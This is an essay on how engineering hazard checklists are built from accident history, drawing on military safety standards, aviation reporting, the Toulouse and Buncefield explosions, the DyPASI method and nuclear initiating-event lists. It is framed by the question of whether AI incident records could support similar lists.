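# Hazard checklists built from accident history, and whether AI's incident record can support them

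## What a hazard checklist is and why engineers trust one

A hazard checklist is a reusable list of things that can make a system dangerous, such as flammable materials, stored pressure, high voltage, or an operator who misreads a display. At the start of each project, safety engineers go through the list and ask whether the new design has each problem. The practice belongs to system safety, a discipline that grew out of American missile and aircraft programmes after the Second World War. Engineers in chemicals, rail, nuclear power, medical devices and aviation use some version of it. Most entries come from accidents. An investigator worked out why someone was hurt, and the cause was added to a list so that later designers could avoid it.

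AI developers and regulators now have their own hazard lists. Some are based on records of past failures, such as crash records for automated vehicles or public collections of AI incident reports. Others cover what researchers think could go wrong with frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), including catastrophes that have never happened. In older industries, an engineer can point to a hazard list as evidence that nobody has overlooked a serious danger. Whether an AI developer can do the same depends on why engineers trust the older lists.

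### Hazards, accidents and safety cases

*System Safety* (2012), the US Department of Defense standard also known as MIL-STD-882E, defines a hazard as a "real or potential condition that could lead to" an unplanned event that kills or injures people, makes them ill, or damages property or the environment. The Department calls the event a mishap; most people call it an accident. A fuel tank with a corroded seam is a hazard even when nothing leaks, and a fire caused by a leak is an accident. If the fuel leaks but drains away before anything ignites it, that is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The OECD, however, uses "AI hazard" for an event that could have led to harm, which is closer to what an engineer would call a near miss.

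A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence relies on safety cases for its equipment, and its *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2007) allows factual, historical and analytical evidence, test results, and judgement.

Developers usually argue that a system is safe one hazard at a time. For example, a pressure vessel could burst, so the designer fits a relief valve and presents the valve's test results. Even if a developer has done this for all forty hazards on a list, the system is acceptably safe only if the list leaves out no important hazard. This premise is called the completeness claim. MOD's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2007) points out why it matters, which is that a project cannot deliberately remove or reduce a danger that nobody on it has recognised. Testing the relief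 valve does not support the completeness claim, because the evidence has to concern the search for hazards. A checklist with a long accident history behind it is one of the few pieces of such evidence that engineers have.

### Four documents that people call a hazard list

A hazard checklist is generic, so an analyst can use the same one for a radar, a forklift truck or a field kitchen. A preliminary hazard list, by contrast, describes one system. Engineers write it early in design, partly by going through checklists and partly by reading about accidents to similar equipment. An entry might be "hydraulic line runs above the exhaust manifold".

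A failure catalogue is an industry's organised record of how its equipment has failed. An entry records, for example, that a type of valve stuck open, how many times, and in what conditions. American government agencies and manufacturers keep one through the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program, where they share reports of defective parts. A good catalogue supplies entries for checklists, but it covers only failures that have already happened. A hazard list must also cover what could happen. The log in which an MOD project records its hazards, for instance, is supposed to include conceivable accidents as well as past ones.

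A risk taxonomy is a set of categories for possible harms or their causes. It need not be based on actual events, and it is easy to make complete if its categories are broad. Dividing all accidents into "technical" and "human", for example, leaves nothing out, but a designer learns nothing from it. Narrower categories are more useful, but it is harder to be sure that they cover everything.

An entry in a failure catalogue shows that something has happened at least once, while an entry in a taxonomy shows only that somebody thought the possibility deserved a category, perhaps with good reason. Several of the AI lists are taxonomies or mix taxonomy with recorded incidents, so it matters which kind of entry a developer cites.

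### How engineers make a preliminary hazard list

MIL-STD-882E describes the procedure as Task 201. The contractor examines the concept for inherent hazards while the Department is still comparing possible kinds of equipment. For example, a vehicle that will carry its own fuel and ammunition has some hazards whatever its design.

The Department of Defense next tells the contractor to review existing information on similar and older systems, beginning with mishap and incident reports. The review also covers other programmes' hazard tracking systems, lessons learned, earlier safety analyses, health hazard information, test documentation, disposal plans, and environmental issues at the sites where people will test or maintain the equipment. The contractor then enters each hazard in a tracking system, with at least a brief description and its causes. For example, someone proposing a vehicle with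 a large battery might read about fires in earlier battery-powered equipment and enter "battery fire", with crushed cells and faulty charging as causes.

A fuller study follows in Task 202, the preliminary hazard analysis. For each hazard, the contractor assesses how severe and how probable a mishap would be, and proposes ways to remove the hazard or reduce the risk. The Department lists twenty headings to consider, including energy sources, inadvertent activation, human error, software, and malfunctions of the system or its parts.

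Those headings amount to a checklist, although Task 201 never mentions checklists. The guidance in earlier editions does. The appendix to the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993) recommends safety design checklists for the preliminary hazard analysis and gives an Air Force design handbook as an example. The department's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000) lists "safety design checklists" among the sources from which a programme should take its design requirements. The official American procedure is therefore based mainly on past mishaps, and it treats the checklist as an aid that summarises them for people who cannot read every report.

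Engineers don't automatically have access to the reports. In 1993 the Department of Defense asked contractors to review the hazard logs of similar systems "if accessible". In the 2000 edition of its safety standard, the Department had program managers, who are government officials, give developers historical safety data. In 2012 it noted that the information the government provides may include lessons learned that people outside the government could not normally obtain. Military contractors compete with one another, so the government, as the customer that has seen all their accidents, is the natural one to pool the records.

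Task 201's sourcing requirement also got weaker between editions. The 1993 version required the contractor to cite the source of every hazard found in the review of past experience. The 2012 version requires at least a description and causal factors for each hazard, and sources are among the further details that a contract may specify. A later reader needs those sources to tell which hazards came from accidents and which came from a meeting. Task 201 is also optional. If a contract invokes the standard without naming any tasks, the contractor must still consider mishap data and lessons from similar systems, but need not produce the preliminary hazard list that Task 201 describes.

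The Department has never promised completeness in the strong sense. Its stated aim in 2000 was to identify and understand "all known hazards", and by 2012 it expected mishap reports and user feedback to reveal new ones after the equipment had entered service. (GlobalSpec, which distributes technical standards, lists one later change to the 2012 edition, from September 2023.)

### What is on a checklist

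MOD's own checklist takes only a few minutes to read. The general part of its *Hazard Checklists* (2007), which the ministry archived in 2015, has seventy-seven entries under eleven headings. The entries for hazardous components include "Lasers", "Explosives" and "Cut and puncture projections". The entries for the operating domain include "Insect, rodent or mould damage", which was presumably added after an animal chewed through wiring. A separate aviation list has a human performance category with twelve items, from crew incapacitation to "In-discipline".

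An entry gives the analyst a type of thing to consider, and the analyst has to supply the rest. MOD states that the contents "are not exhaustive" and wants people who understand the system to use the list imaginatively, as a prompt for discussion. It expects the list to be much less useful when people apply it narrowly or have only a vague grasp of the equipment.

The last heading, threats to programmable electronic systems, has two entries, "Viruses" and "Security breaches". The rest of the checklist says little about software beyond the phrase "Hardware and software controls" under interfaces. No entry specifically prompts an analyst to consider a program that runs exactly as written and still does the wrong thing. Safety engineers knew about such failures by then. Fourteen years earlier, the Department of Defense had told contractors to consider software commands that were inadvertent,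 missing, mistimed or of the wrong magnitude.

The successor, MOD's *Preliminary Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2022), has the same seventy-seven entries in its general checklist and adds one for electromagnetic interference with programmable systems, such as interference with the satellite signals that a navigation receiver needs. This stability is reassuring for most of the list, because dropped loads, fire, noise and toxic fumes hurt people in 2022 in much the same way as in 2007. It is less reassuring for software, which changed enormously over those fifteen years.

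The list also closely resembles the headings for the preliminary hazard analysis in the American standard of 1993. Both start with hazardous components, followed by interfaces between parts of the system, and both include material compatibilities, inadvertent activation and crash safety. Neither document states that one list came from the other, but the overlap looks too close to be a coincidence. If the lists share a source, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are complete than it seems, because they were not compiled independently.

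MOD's procedure allows for most of these weaknesses. The MOD guidance of 2007 treats a checklist as useful for most projects but rules it out as the only method, except for standard installations whose hazards have already been studied in more detail elsewhere. Under the guidance, other projects should combine a checklist with accident history and structured group methods. In a structured what-if exercise, a team asks what would happen if various things went wrong. In a hazard and operability study, the team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to what each part of a design is meant to do. MOD's stated aim in combining methods is to "maximise the proportion of hazards identified", which implies that some may be missed.

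The team then records the documents it started from, the checklist it used, the people it consulted, and the hazards and accident sequences it found. These records go into the safety case. MOD gives two reasons for this structure: to reduce the chance of missing an important hazard, and to demonstrate that the approach was thorough. But a team can tick through seventy-seven entries in an afternoon and appear thorough on paper without looking carefully for hazards. MOD's *Hazard Identification and Analysis*, which covers the later, more detailed stage, has projects demonstrate that their process was adequate and their techniques suitable. An assessor can check that process but can't inspect hazards that are missing from the list.

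Some hazard lists appear in international standards. ISO 12100, on the safety of machinery, has an annex of example hazards grouped by origin, including mechanical, electrical, thermal, noise, vibration, radiation and ergonomic hazards, and those from the machine's surroundings. ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices, has a similar annex that lists performance problems, such as a wrong dose or lost data, alongside energy and chemical hazards. Both annexes are informative, meaning they impose no requirements. Putting a list in a standard gives every manufacturer and inspector the same starting point, but the list then changes only as fast as a committee revises the standard. ISO published one edition of ISO 14971 in 2007 and the next in 2019.

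### Where the authority comes from

Civil aviation offers the strongest case for believing that a hazard checklist is nearly complete. The crash of TWA Flight 514 illustrates most of the process that supports this belief, including a part that was missing at the time.

On 1 December 1974 the crew of a TWA Boeing 727 descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that pilots and controllers understood "cleared for the approach" differently. The crew thought it allowed them to descend, while the controller thought the crew was still responsible for staying clear of the terrain. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for passing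 the warning to other airlines.

The United flight was a precursor, a lesser event that contains part of the sequence leading to a serious accident. Precursors matter because they are far more common than accidents and the witnesses are alive to describe them. But witnesses may keep quiet if a report would reveal that they broke a rule. To encourage them to report, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes identifying details before publishing anything. The FAA agrees not to use the reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days. Because reporting is voluntary, nobody can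 compute an accident rate from ASRS, but the reports can give engineers earlier notice of mechanisms that might later kill people.

Accident investigation, by contrast, is compulsory. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, the country where an accident happens must open an investigation. Its sole objective is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Flight recorders give investigators data that most industries lack. The investigators' findings can become law. After Flight 514, the FAA began requiring pilots cleared for an approach to keep to the last assigned altitude until the aircraft reaches a published segment of the route. It also required large airliners to carry a device that warns the crew when the aircraft is too close to the ground.

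The last factor is the volume of flights. Airlines make tens of millions a year, in a fairly small number of aircraft types and under similar procedures.

Put together, these support an argument from silence. Suppose that some important type of hazard is missing from aviation's lists. With so much flying it would probably have caused an accident by now, or at least a near miss. Somebody would have noticed and reported it, investigators would have traced the cause, and a regulator or manufacturer would have written it down. So it would be on the lists after all. The argument is a good one, and it is only as good as its weakest step. Mature industries have still suffered accidents that were missing from their plants' hazard lists, at Toulouse in 2001 and Buncefield in 2005 for example. The steps turn into five conditions that one can put to any hazard list:

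1. The same mechanisms recur. Past accidents inform a list only so far as the next system can fail in the ways that earlier ones did. Even for equipment bought off the shelf, with a service history of its own, MOD wants a fresh look for hazards that a new use, new interfaces or a different environment might introduce. A technology whose capabilities change every year strains this condition more than any other.

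2. People notice the events and report them. A crashed airliner is hard to overlook. A wrong answer that a user believes, or a fault that corrects itself, may leave no trace that anyone recognises as an incident. Fear of punishment and of bad publicity thins out the record further.

3. Somebody investigates the causes. "Aircraft hit mountain" is a report, but it would have been no use to the next crew. The useful entry was about the meaning of a clearance, and it took investigators with access to recordings and the authority to ask questions to find it.

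4. Exposure is large relative to the rarity of the hazard. Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents could have occurred, such as flights or miles driven. If a hazard causes an accident once in N flights on average, and flights are independent, the chance of seeing no such accident in n flights is about e^(−n/N). Take a hazard that strikes once in ten million flights. After one million flights there is still a 90% chance that it has never shown itself; after thirty million the chance is down to 5%. As a rule of thumb, n uneventful flights rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about 3/n. The Department of Defense generally takes "improbable" to mean less than one in a million, and the 2000 edition counts this over the life of an item. To support such a rating from experience alone, about three million items would have to live out their service lives without the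 mishap. Few military programmes build anything in those numbers, so the rating has to come from analysis.

5. The lessons return to the list. Somebody has to own the list, read the investigations and make the change, and the people designing or operating the next system have to be working from the new version. In the autumn of 1974 the lesson about Dulles existed, in writing, at one airline.

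## Toulouse 2001 and Buncefield 2005: accidents missing from the plants' hazard lists

Precedents for the explosions at Toulouse and Buncefield, the oldest from 1921, were in the published literature, which made them much easier to find than United's warning about Dulles. The operators of both sites still left such an explosion out of the worst cases they planned for.

Both sites came under the Seveso directives, European laws that followed a release of dioxin from a chemical plant at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. The directives require the operator of a site with large stocks of dangerous substances to write a safety report, a form of safety case, that systematically identifies the possible accidents. Authorities use the worst cases when they license the site, restrict building around it and plan for emergencies. So if the operator leaves out a scenario, the town's planners will probably leave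 it out too.

In a 2012 doctoral thesis in chemical engineering, *Development of Advanced Tools and Methods for the Assessment and Management*, Paltrinieri studied the Toulouse and Buncefield accidents as examples of atypical scenarios. An atypical scenario is one that standard hazard identification misses because it differs from what people expect to go wrong, or from the worst case they have chosen.

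### Toulouse

The AZF factory in Toulouse made ammonium nitrate, fertilisers based on it, and other chemicals, including chlorinated compounds for swimming pools. One warehouse held ammonium nitrate that had failed to meet its specification and was awaiting recycling at other plants. The safety report listed a fire as the worst case for stored ammonium nitrate. The worst cases for the whole site were releases of ammonia or chlorine, and the safety perimeters and emergency plans were based on those.

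The warehouse exploded on 21 September 2001. Investigators ruled out a fire or a smaller explosion as the trigger. Court experts found it most credible that somebody had brought chlorinated compounds into the warehouse by mistake, and that the contaminated ammonium nitrate decomposed and then exploded. Thirty people died. Paltrinieri gives estimates of 10,000 physical injuries, 14,000 cases of acute stress, 27,000 damaged houses and losses of €1.5 to 2.5 billion. The site also stored considerable amounts of ammonia and chlorine, which could have made the accident worse.

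The fertiliser industry had thought about an explosion, but its guideline excluded it because the industry considered ammonium nitrate in normal storage very unlikely to become polluted or confined. The Seveso rules did not explicitly cover off-specification ammonium nitrate until a 2003 amendment, which put it at a similar level of risk to ammonium nitrate made for explosives.

### Buncefield

Buncefield, in Hertfordshire, was the fifth largest of 108 oil storage sites in the UK. The worst case in its safety report was a large pool fire, in which spilled fuel burns where it lies. The analysts had initially considered a vapour cloud explosion, in which fuel evaporates, mixes with air and explodes when ignited, but only for the tanker loading area, not for the storage tanks.

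At about 18:50 on 10 December 2005, Tank 912 began to receive unleaded petrol from a pipeline. Its level gauge stuck at around 03:00 the next morning, while petrol kept arriving at about 550 cubic metres an hour, so the control room saw a steady reading and got no alarm. A separate switch near the top of the tank should have shut off the flow, but it needed a padlock to hold it in its working position, and nobody had fitted the padlock after a test. The depot's supervisors could not check the flow themselves because they had no access to the pipeline's control system.

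The tank was full at about 05:20, according to later calculations. Petrol ran over the top, hit a deflector plate and then a girder on the side of the tank, and fell as droplets, which evaporated far faster than a pool would have. By 05:46 the vapour was about two metres deep and flowing out in all directions. It reached the car parks of neighbouring businesses and exploded at 06:01.

More than 250,000 litres had escaped. The fire spread to over twenty large tanks and burned for five days. Damage came to about £1 billion. Forty-three people had minor injuries but nobody died, probably partly because the business premises nearby were almost empty early on a Sunday. The strength of the blast surprised the experts. One method in use at the time would have predicted an overpressure of 20 to 50 millibars in an open car park, but the investigators' best estimate from the damage was 700 to 1,000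 millibars.

### The earlier explosions

Paltrinieri lists four major ammonium nitrate explosions before Toulouse and seven vapour cloud explosions of petrol at oil depots before Buncefield.

| Substance | Date | Place | How it started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate | 21 September 1921 | Oppau, Germany | Explosives used to loosen a fertiliser mix |
| Ammonium nitrate | 16 April 1947 | Texas City, USA | Fire on a cargo ship |
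| Ammonium nitrate | 28 July 1947 | Brest, France | Fire on a cargo ship |
| Ammonium nitrate | 23 January 1954 | Red Sea | Fire on a cargo ship |
| Petrol | April 1962 | Houston, USA | Leak from a tank |
| Petrol | 27 January 1977 | Baytown, USA | Overfilling of a ship |
| Petrol | 7 January 1983 | Newark, USA | Overfilling of a tank |
| Petrol | 21 December 1985 | Naples, Italy | Overfilling of a tank |
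| Petrol | 7 October 1991 | St Herblain, France | Leak from a transfer line |
| Petrol | 2 January 1993 | Jacksonville, USA | Overfilling of a tank |
| Petrol | 2 December 1999 | Laem Chabang, Thailand | Overfilling of a tank |

The Oppau explosion killed 450 people eighty years to the day before Toulouse. Paltrinieri reports an average of one petrol explosion every five years since the mid-1960s, but his dates work out to about one every six years between 1962 and Buncefield. Five of the seven explosions began when someone overfilled a tank or a ship.

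Some later papers give a longer list. *Prevention of atypical accident scenarios* (Paltrinieri, Cozzani and colleagues, 2012) counts nine accidents similar to Buncefield, but two of them happened afterwards, so the depot's analysts could have learned from only seven. The later two were vapour cloud explosions at fuel depots in San Juan Bay, Puerto Rico, and Jaipur, India, within a week of each other in October 2009. Eleven people died at Jaipur. The industry had heard of Buncefield by then, but those depots had still not put its lesson into practice.

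### Why the analysts did not use the record

At Toulouse, people inferred safety from the absence of accidents, much as aviation engineers do. After the mid-1950s, the ammonium nitrate industry had tighter standards and better additives to prevent caking, and the large explosions stopped. According to Paltrinieri, people took the decades without them as proof that the risk was under control. But those decades were at best evidence about ammonium nitrate that workers kept clean and stored properly, and the Toulouse warehouse held rejected product.

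The old accidents were also easy to dismiss. Three had happened on burning ships, two of them carrying more than 3,000 tonnes of ammonium nitrate, and at Oppau workers were using explosives. Engineers reasonably concluded from these few cases that ammonium nitrate would hardly ever explode without confinement or a strong source of ignition.

The Buncefield explosion was missing from the plant's hazard list partly because experts thought a cloud of petrol vapour would only flash and burn in the open, and needed walls or dense pipework around it to produce a strong blast. Nobody had realised that the tank's design would turn an overflow into a shower of droplets. The analysts also assumed that such an accident was improbable, although Paltrinieri cites one estimate that overfilling happens once in every 3,300 filling operations. At that rate, a tank filled daily would overflow about once in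 nine years.

Paltrinieri also gives more mundane reasons, which probably matter more in an ordinary year. Analysts usually look in a few accident databases or ask the people who run the plant. The databases record mainly technical causes, and analysts have little time for this work and too few resources to check that the information is complete. So they rely on colleagues' studies of similar plants or on old site documents. If the earlier study leaves out an explosion, the new one will too, and an assessor who compares them will find no discrepancy.

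### Unknown knowns and unknown unknowns

Paltrinieri sorts scenarios with a table he adapted from a 2002 remark by Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary. The table classifies events by whether knowledge of them exists and whether the analysts realise this. An unknown known is an event that has already happened or been studied, although the analysts don't realise that they could know about it. An unknown unknown has never happened, or has left no record, and nobody is aware that the knowledge is missing. Paltrinieri classes both Toulouse and Buncefield as unknown knowns.

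The label doesn't quite fit, because at both sites somebody had considered an explosion of some kind and dismissed it. A later definition by Paltrinieri, Øien and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Accident Scenarios*, fits better because it includes scenarios that analysts deliberately leave out without an adequate and transparent assessment of the risk. A claim that a hazard list is complete has to cover the hazards that analysts dismissed as well as those they never thought of. The dismissed hazards are easier to audit, provided that the analysts recorded what they removed and why.

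One response to these accidents was to write another checklist. *Towards a checklist for identification of atypical event scenarios*, a paper in the archive of INERIS, the French institute for industrial risks, describes an effort to study such accidents under a common scheme and turn the findings into checklist questions. Paltrinieri's thesis makes five similar recommendations, including that analysts search past accidents and experiments, consult people who know them, and consider very severe scenarios when choosing a worst case. He also saw that such advice is limited by the experience of whoever follows it and can take a lot of time.

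### How DyPASI works

His answer was DyPASI, the Dynamic Procedure for Atypical Scenarios Identification. It extends the bow-tie, a standard diagram with a loss of containment, such as a large leak, at its centre, causes branching to the left and consequences to the right. The thesis divides the procedure into six steps, which *DyPASI Methodology* (Paltrinieri, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2013) rearranges into five, numbered from 0. A petrol tank serves as an example.

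**Step 0** is to draw the ordinary bow-tie diagram. For a petrol tank, it might run from a leak to a pool of petrol to a pool fire.

In **Step 1**, the analyst searches for scenarios that the diagram may lack. The analyst chooses databases, writes a query and discards irrelevant results. The search terms for the petrol tank included "oil depot", "atmospheric storage" and "gasoline".

**Step 2** ranks the results by relevance and by severity, on a scale from near miss to disaster, to decide which deserve action. The search on petrol tanks returned 79 records. Paltrinieri and colleagues put the ten vapour cloud explosions at the top, as disasters, and 27 ruptures, leaks, spills and overfillings at the bottom, as mishaps. The ranking works here because the databases already included explosions caused by overfilling. Before the first such explosion, an analyst using the same scale would have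 put overfilling, the precursor that mattered, near the bottom.

Step 3 turns each chosen scenario into a chain of causes and consequences, and adds to the bow-tie diagram only the links the diagram is missing. For a depot like Buncefield, the new link was falling petrol breaking up into droplets.

In **Step 4**, analysts add safety measures and mark each one green if it worked in past accidents, orange if it failed in at least one, and red if it is a new suggestion. One suggestion for the petrol tank was an overflow pipe to keep fuel from spilling over the roof.

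The procedure is "dynamic" in the sense that analysts can repeat it whenever a new warning appears, without redoing the whole study.

### What the tests found

Before he built DyPASI, Paltrinieri ran a small retrospective test to check whether an existing method would identify the Toulouse and Buncefield accidents when applied to the sites as they were beforehand. He used MIMAH, which came from a European research project and generates bow-tie diagrams from the type of equipment and the properties of the substance. It did not properly capture either accident, so he had to add branches by hand.

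The hazard list came close to covering the Buncefield accident. MIMAH's standard outcomes include vapour cloud explosions, and the diagram seems to have included one that began with an evaporating pool. But it left out the droplets, which made the cloud so large. A list can therefore name the right type of accident without helping anyone foresee the one that happens.

Paltrinieri chose these two accidents because the safety reports had missed them, so they can't be used to estimate how often safety reports miss major accidents. To estimate that, a researcher would need a record of every major accident at a set of sites over some period, including those the safety reports had listed.

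Paltrinieri and colleagues present the Buncefield depot as a case where DyPASI can pick up atypical scenarios from past events, but the events they mention include Buncefield itself, so this success isn't a blind test either. A search in 2004 would plausibly have worked too, given the seven earlier explosions, but the analyst would still have had to believe the results.

New technologies, such as terminals that turn liquefied natural gas back into gas, were a harder test. For the storage tanks of a floating terminal, Paltrinieri added five scenarios that MIMAH had not produced: terrorist attack, asphyxiation, cold burns, damage to structures from extreme cold, and rapid phase transition. In a rapid phase transition, the very cold liquid touches water and boils so fast that it causes a blast. Such blasts had occurred at least five times between the mid-1960s and the mid-1990s.

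Across the whole floating terminal, he counted 267 dangerous phenomena, such as fires and explosions, from MIMAH and a further 195 from DyPASI. Much of that increase is probably a handful of scenarios recurring in many diagrams. MIMAH was also a weak baseline. A European standard of 1996 already mentioned rapid phase transition, and Paltrinieri acknowledges that specialists usually consider damage from cold. He showed that DyPASI improves on a general-purpose method, but not that it finds what a gas specialist would overlook.

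The other case was carbon capture, in which a plant separates carbon dioxide from fuel or exhaust gases and sends it away for storage. Paltrinieri found no past accidents at capture plants, so he used other releases of the gas. Fire-extinguishing systems that use carbon dioxide had killed 119 people in 62 incidents. Natural releases in Indonesia and Cameroon had killed about 1,900, most of them at Lake Nyos in 1986. He drew on these and on technical studies to add scenarios such as a heavy cloud that spreads along the ground from a leaking pipeline. He also noted that concentrated carbon dioxide is toxic and harms people well before they run short of oxygen.

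A few months earlier, 18 experts had studied the same technology in a series of structured brainstorming meetings. Paltrinieri reports that both methods generally identified the same atypical scenarios. This is the most encouraging result for DyPASI, because it suggests that one analyst with a good library can roughly match a group of specialists. Both methods might still have missed scenarios, since both depended on what people already knew about carbon dioxide.

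### Events with no record

DyPASI can identify only hazards that somebody has written about, because Step 1 is a search of existing information. That information can come from an experiment or a theoretical study as well as a past accident. Paltrinieri writes in the thesis that, even with DyPASI, hazard identification is "obviously unable" to identify events that have never occurred and about which no suitable information exists. Paltrinieri and colleagues also acknowledge this limit and call improved hazard identification a reactive approach.

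For unknown unknowns, Paltrinieri and colleagues use a method called REWI (Resilience based Early Warning Indicators). With it, managers track conditions that make many kinds of accident more likely, rather than naming hazards. The paper's examples for an oil depot include the staff's average experience with the system, the largest number of simultaneous operations in the past month, and the fraction of known past events that reviewers considered when they revised the safety report.

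The 2012 paper on REWI concludes that the method would probably have prevented Buncefield. That is hard to accept as a test of the method, because the researchers added some of the indicators after comparing their first set with the causes of the accident. The general idea is still sensible, since a depot with rested operators and a working padlock is better protected against accidents that nobody has imagined. But good scores on these indicators are not evidence that the depot's hazard list is complete.

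### Bad use of history, or weak lists?

An engineer might reply that none of this shows a flaw in hazard lists, because earlier explosions were on record and the analysts should have looked for them. Paltrinieri, Dechy and colleagues come close to this position in *Lessons Learned from Toulouse and Buncefield Disasters* (2012), where they propose using experience and available information more effectively, rather than a new method.

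The reply is mostly right about Buncefield. Workers had already overfilled petrol tanks at Newark, Naples, Jacksonville and Laem Chabang, and the vapour had exploded each time. An analyst could have listed "overfilling, vapour cloud explosion" without understanding the blast. Reading 79 records would take perhaps a few days.

Toulouse is less clear. An analyst who knew about all four earlier explosions would still have had to decide whether burning ships and a heap broken up with explosives were relevant to a quiet warehouse. The similarity is obvious now partly because the warehouse exploded, and Paltrinieri warns about hindsight bias. The record showed that ammonium nitrate can explode, but not the conditions under which it would next do so.

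The reply also supports the completeness claim less than it seems to. People who rely on a safety report see only the finished list, and a list from a thorough search can look much like one copied from a neighbouring plant. The law required both operators to identify hazards systematically, and their industries had decades of accidents to learn from. If analysts could miss recorded explosions under those conditions, an assessor needs to see the databases, queries and results of the search, and the reason for each exclusion. Better searching is also little help to an industry that has no accidents to search, such as nuclear power in its early years.

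## Nuclear power: listing hazards before the accidents happened

By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for a total of about 300 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). No commercial water-cooled reactor had suffered a core melt, the accident people feared most because it could release a great deal of radioactive material. In a core melt, the fuel loses its cooling and overheats, which can happen even after the reactor shuts down because the fuel keeps producing heat. Naval reactors had run for about another 2,000 reactor-years, but nobody was sure how far their record applied to power stations.

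Three hundred reactor-years without a meltdown rule out only meltdown rates above about one in a hundred per reactor per year, by the same rule of thumb used for uneventful flights. At that rate, a country with a hundred reactors would average one meltdown a year. Engineers therefore could not get the hazards or their probabilities from past accidents, and had to work them out from the plant's design.

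### Design-basis accidents

Their first method was to choose a set of severe accidents, called design-basis accidents, and build the plant to survive them. An accident could be on the list even if nobody had ever seen it happen. The best-known is a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit, with water pouring out of both ends. The designer must provide emergency systems that would still keep the fuel cool, with spares in case one fails.

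An appendix to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) describes a gap in the design-basis method. Conventional analysts specified enough redundancy to give some assurance that the safety systems would work, but they did not then consider how likely those systems were to fail completely, or what would happen if they did. A design-basis list therefore covers the accidents a plant should withstand and, by construction, leaves out the worse ones.

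In 1957, an earlier government study, WASH-740, had put an upper bound on the consequences of a large accident. Experts at the time did not think they could estimate the probability of one.

### The initiating events in WASH-1400

The *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known by its report number, WASH-1400, treated every failure as possible and assigned it a probability. The team began with initiating events, the first disturbances in sequences that could damage the reactor, and used event trees to trace each one forward. If the pumps that supply water to the steam generators stop, for example, the tree branches on whether the reactor shuts down and whether the backup pumps start. Some branches end in a melted core. The team also used fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes.

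*Defining initiating events for purposes of probabilistic safety assessment* (1993), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the fullest account of the lists. For boiling water reactors, the WASH-1400 team chose 20 categories of transient and 4 of coolant loss. A transient is a disturbance that leaves the coolant in place, such as a turbine stopping suddenly. For pressurised water reactors, which keep the water in the reactor under pressure and use it to boil water in a second circuit, the team chose 23 categories of transient and 6 of coolant loss.

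The team sorted pipe breaks by size: half an inch to two inches, two to six inches, and anything larger. These categories reflect what the plant must do to recover, which depends much more on the size of a break than on its cause. Small and large leaks need different pumps at different times.

The team used records from other industries to estimate how often pipes would break or a reactor vessel would burst. Oil refineries and conventional power stations have many pipes and vessels, and some do break. According to the IAEA, most later studies still used the 1975 figure for the vessel.

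Frequency estimates for the same hazard could differ more than a thousandfold. In the first phase of a German risk study, analysts estimated the frequency of a large pipe break at 2.7 in 10,000 per year, the same figure as in WASH-1400. In the second phase, they estimated it at below one in ten million per year but kept the pipe break on the list.

### Four ways to find initiating events

IAEA recommends that analysts use at least four methods together, because each looks at the plant from a different angle.

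One method is engineering evaluation, in which analysts go through the plant's systems and major components and ask how each could fail, whether by not operating, operating when it shouldn't, or breaking. They have to include partial failures, which are more common than complete ones and often harder to notice. This is the best way to find problems specific to one plant. For example, at Oconee, a three-reactor station in South Carolina, a loss of compressed air could shut down a reactor and also disable instruments and equipment that operators would need to handle the shutdown.

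Analysts also consult earlier lists. The team studying the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi drew on about ten studies of other American reactors, then added two years of Grand Gulf's own shutdown records and reviewed its design for special problems. Without those additions, the team could have inherited an omission from an earlier study, as the analysts at Toulouse and Buncefield could.

Operating experience is the third source, and it made the lists much longer. In 1978 the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the American utilities' research body, collected 1,459 transients from 172 plant-years of operation. EPRI expanded the 20 categories for boiling water reactors to 37, and the 23 for pressurised water reactors to 41. Two later updates, one by EPRI and one by the contractor EG&G, raised the total to 5,406 events over 674 plant-years and kept the same categories.

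This looks like good evidence that the list was nearly complete, at least for common events. But its categories include "Cause unknown" and "Spurious trips-cause unknown", which could cover almost any event. And 674 plant-years is far too short to capture events that happen once in 10,000 plant-years, which the IAEA does not expect operating experience to reveal.

The fourth method is deduction. In a master logic diagram, the analyst starts from the outcome to be avoided, called the top event, and divides it into the ways it could come about, until the bottom row consists of initiating events. A simplified branch might run as follows:

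1. The top event is a large release of radioactive material from the plant.
2. Most of the material is in the fuel. For a large release, the fuel must overheat and the material must get past the containment, the sealed building around the reactor.
3. Fuel overheats if it loses its cooling water, for example through a hole in the cooling circuit.
4. If the hole is inside the containment, pumps can collect the spilled water and return it, and the building can hold what the fuel gives off. So the analyst looks for places where the circuit could lose water *outside* the building.
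5. Some pipes connect the circuit to low-pressure equipment outside. Only valves keep the high-pressure water out of them. If the valves fail, the water can burst the weaker equipment, and it escapes where no pump can recover it.

The resulting entry is an interfacing-system loss-of-coolant accident, which the WASH-1400 team called event V. It is dangerous because a single failure drains the reactor and opens a path around the containment. The team found the weakness, which involved check valves (valves that let water through in one direction only), by analysis rather than from an accident. By 1978 it had already been addressed at the affected reactors. This is probably the best single argument for making a hazard list by deduction.

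The upper steps are hard to get wrong, since they follow from where the radioactive material is and what surrounds it. Step 5, however, requires an engineer to know which pipes cross the wall, and the diagram won't reveal a pipe the engineer has forgotten. The IAEA likewise says that a master logic diagram helps the analyst with completeness, but that the list of specific causes at the bottom can still have gaps.

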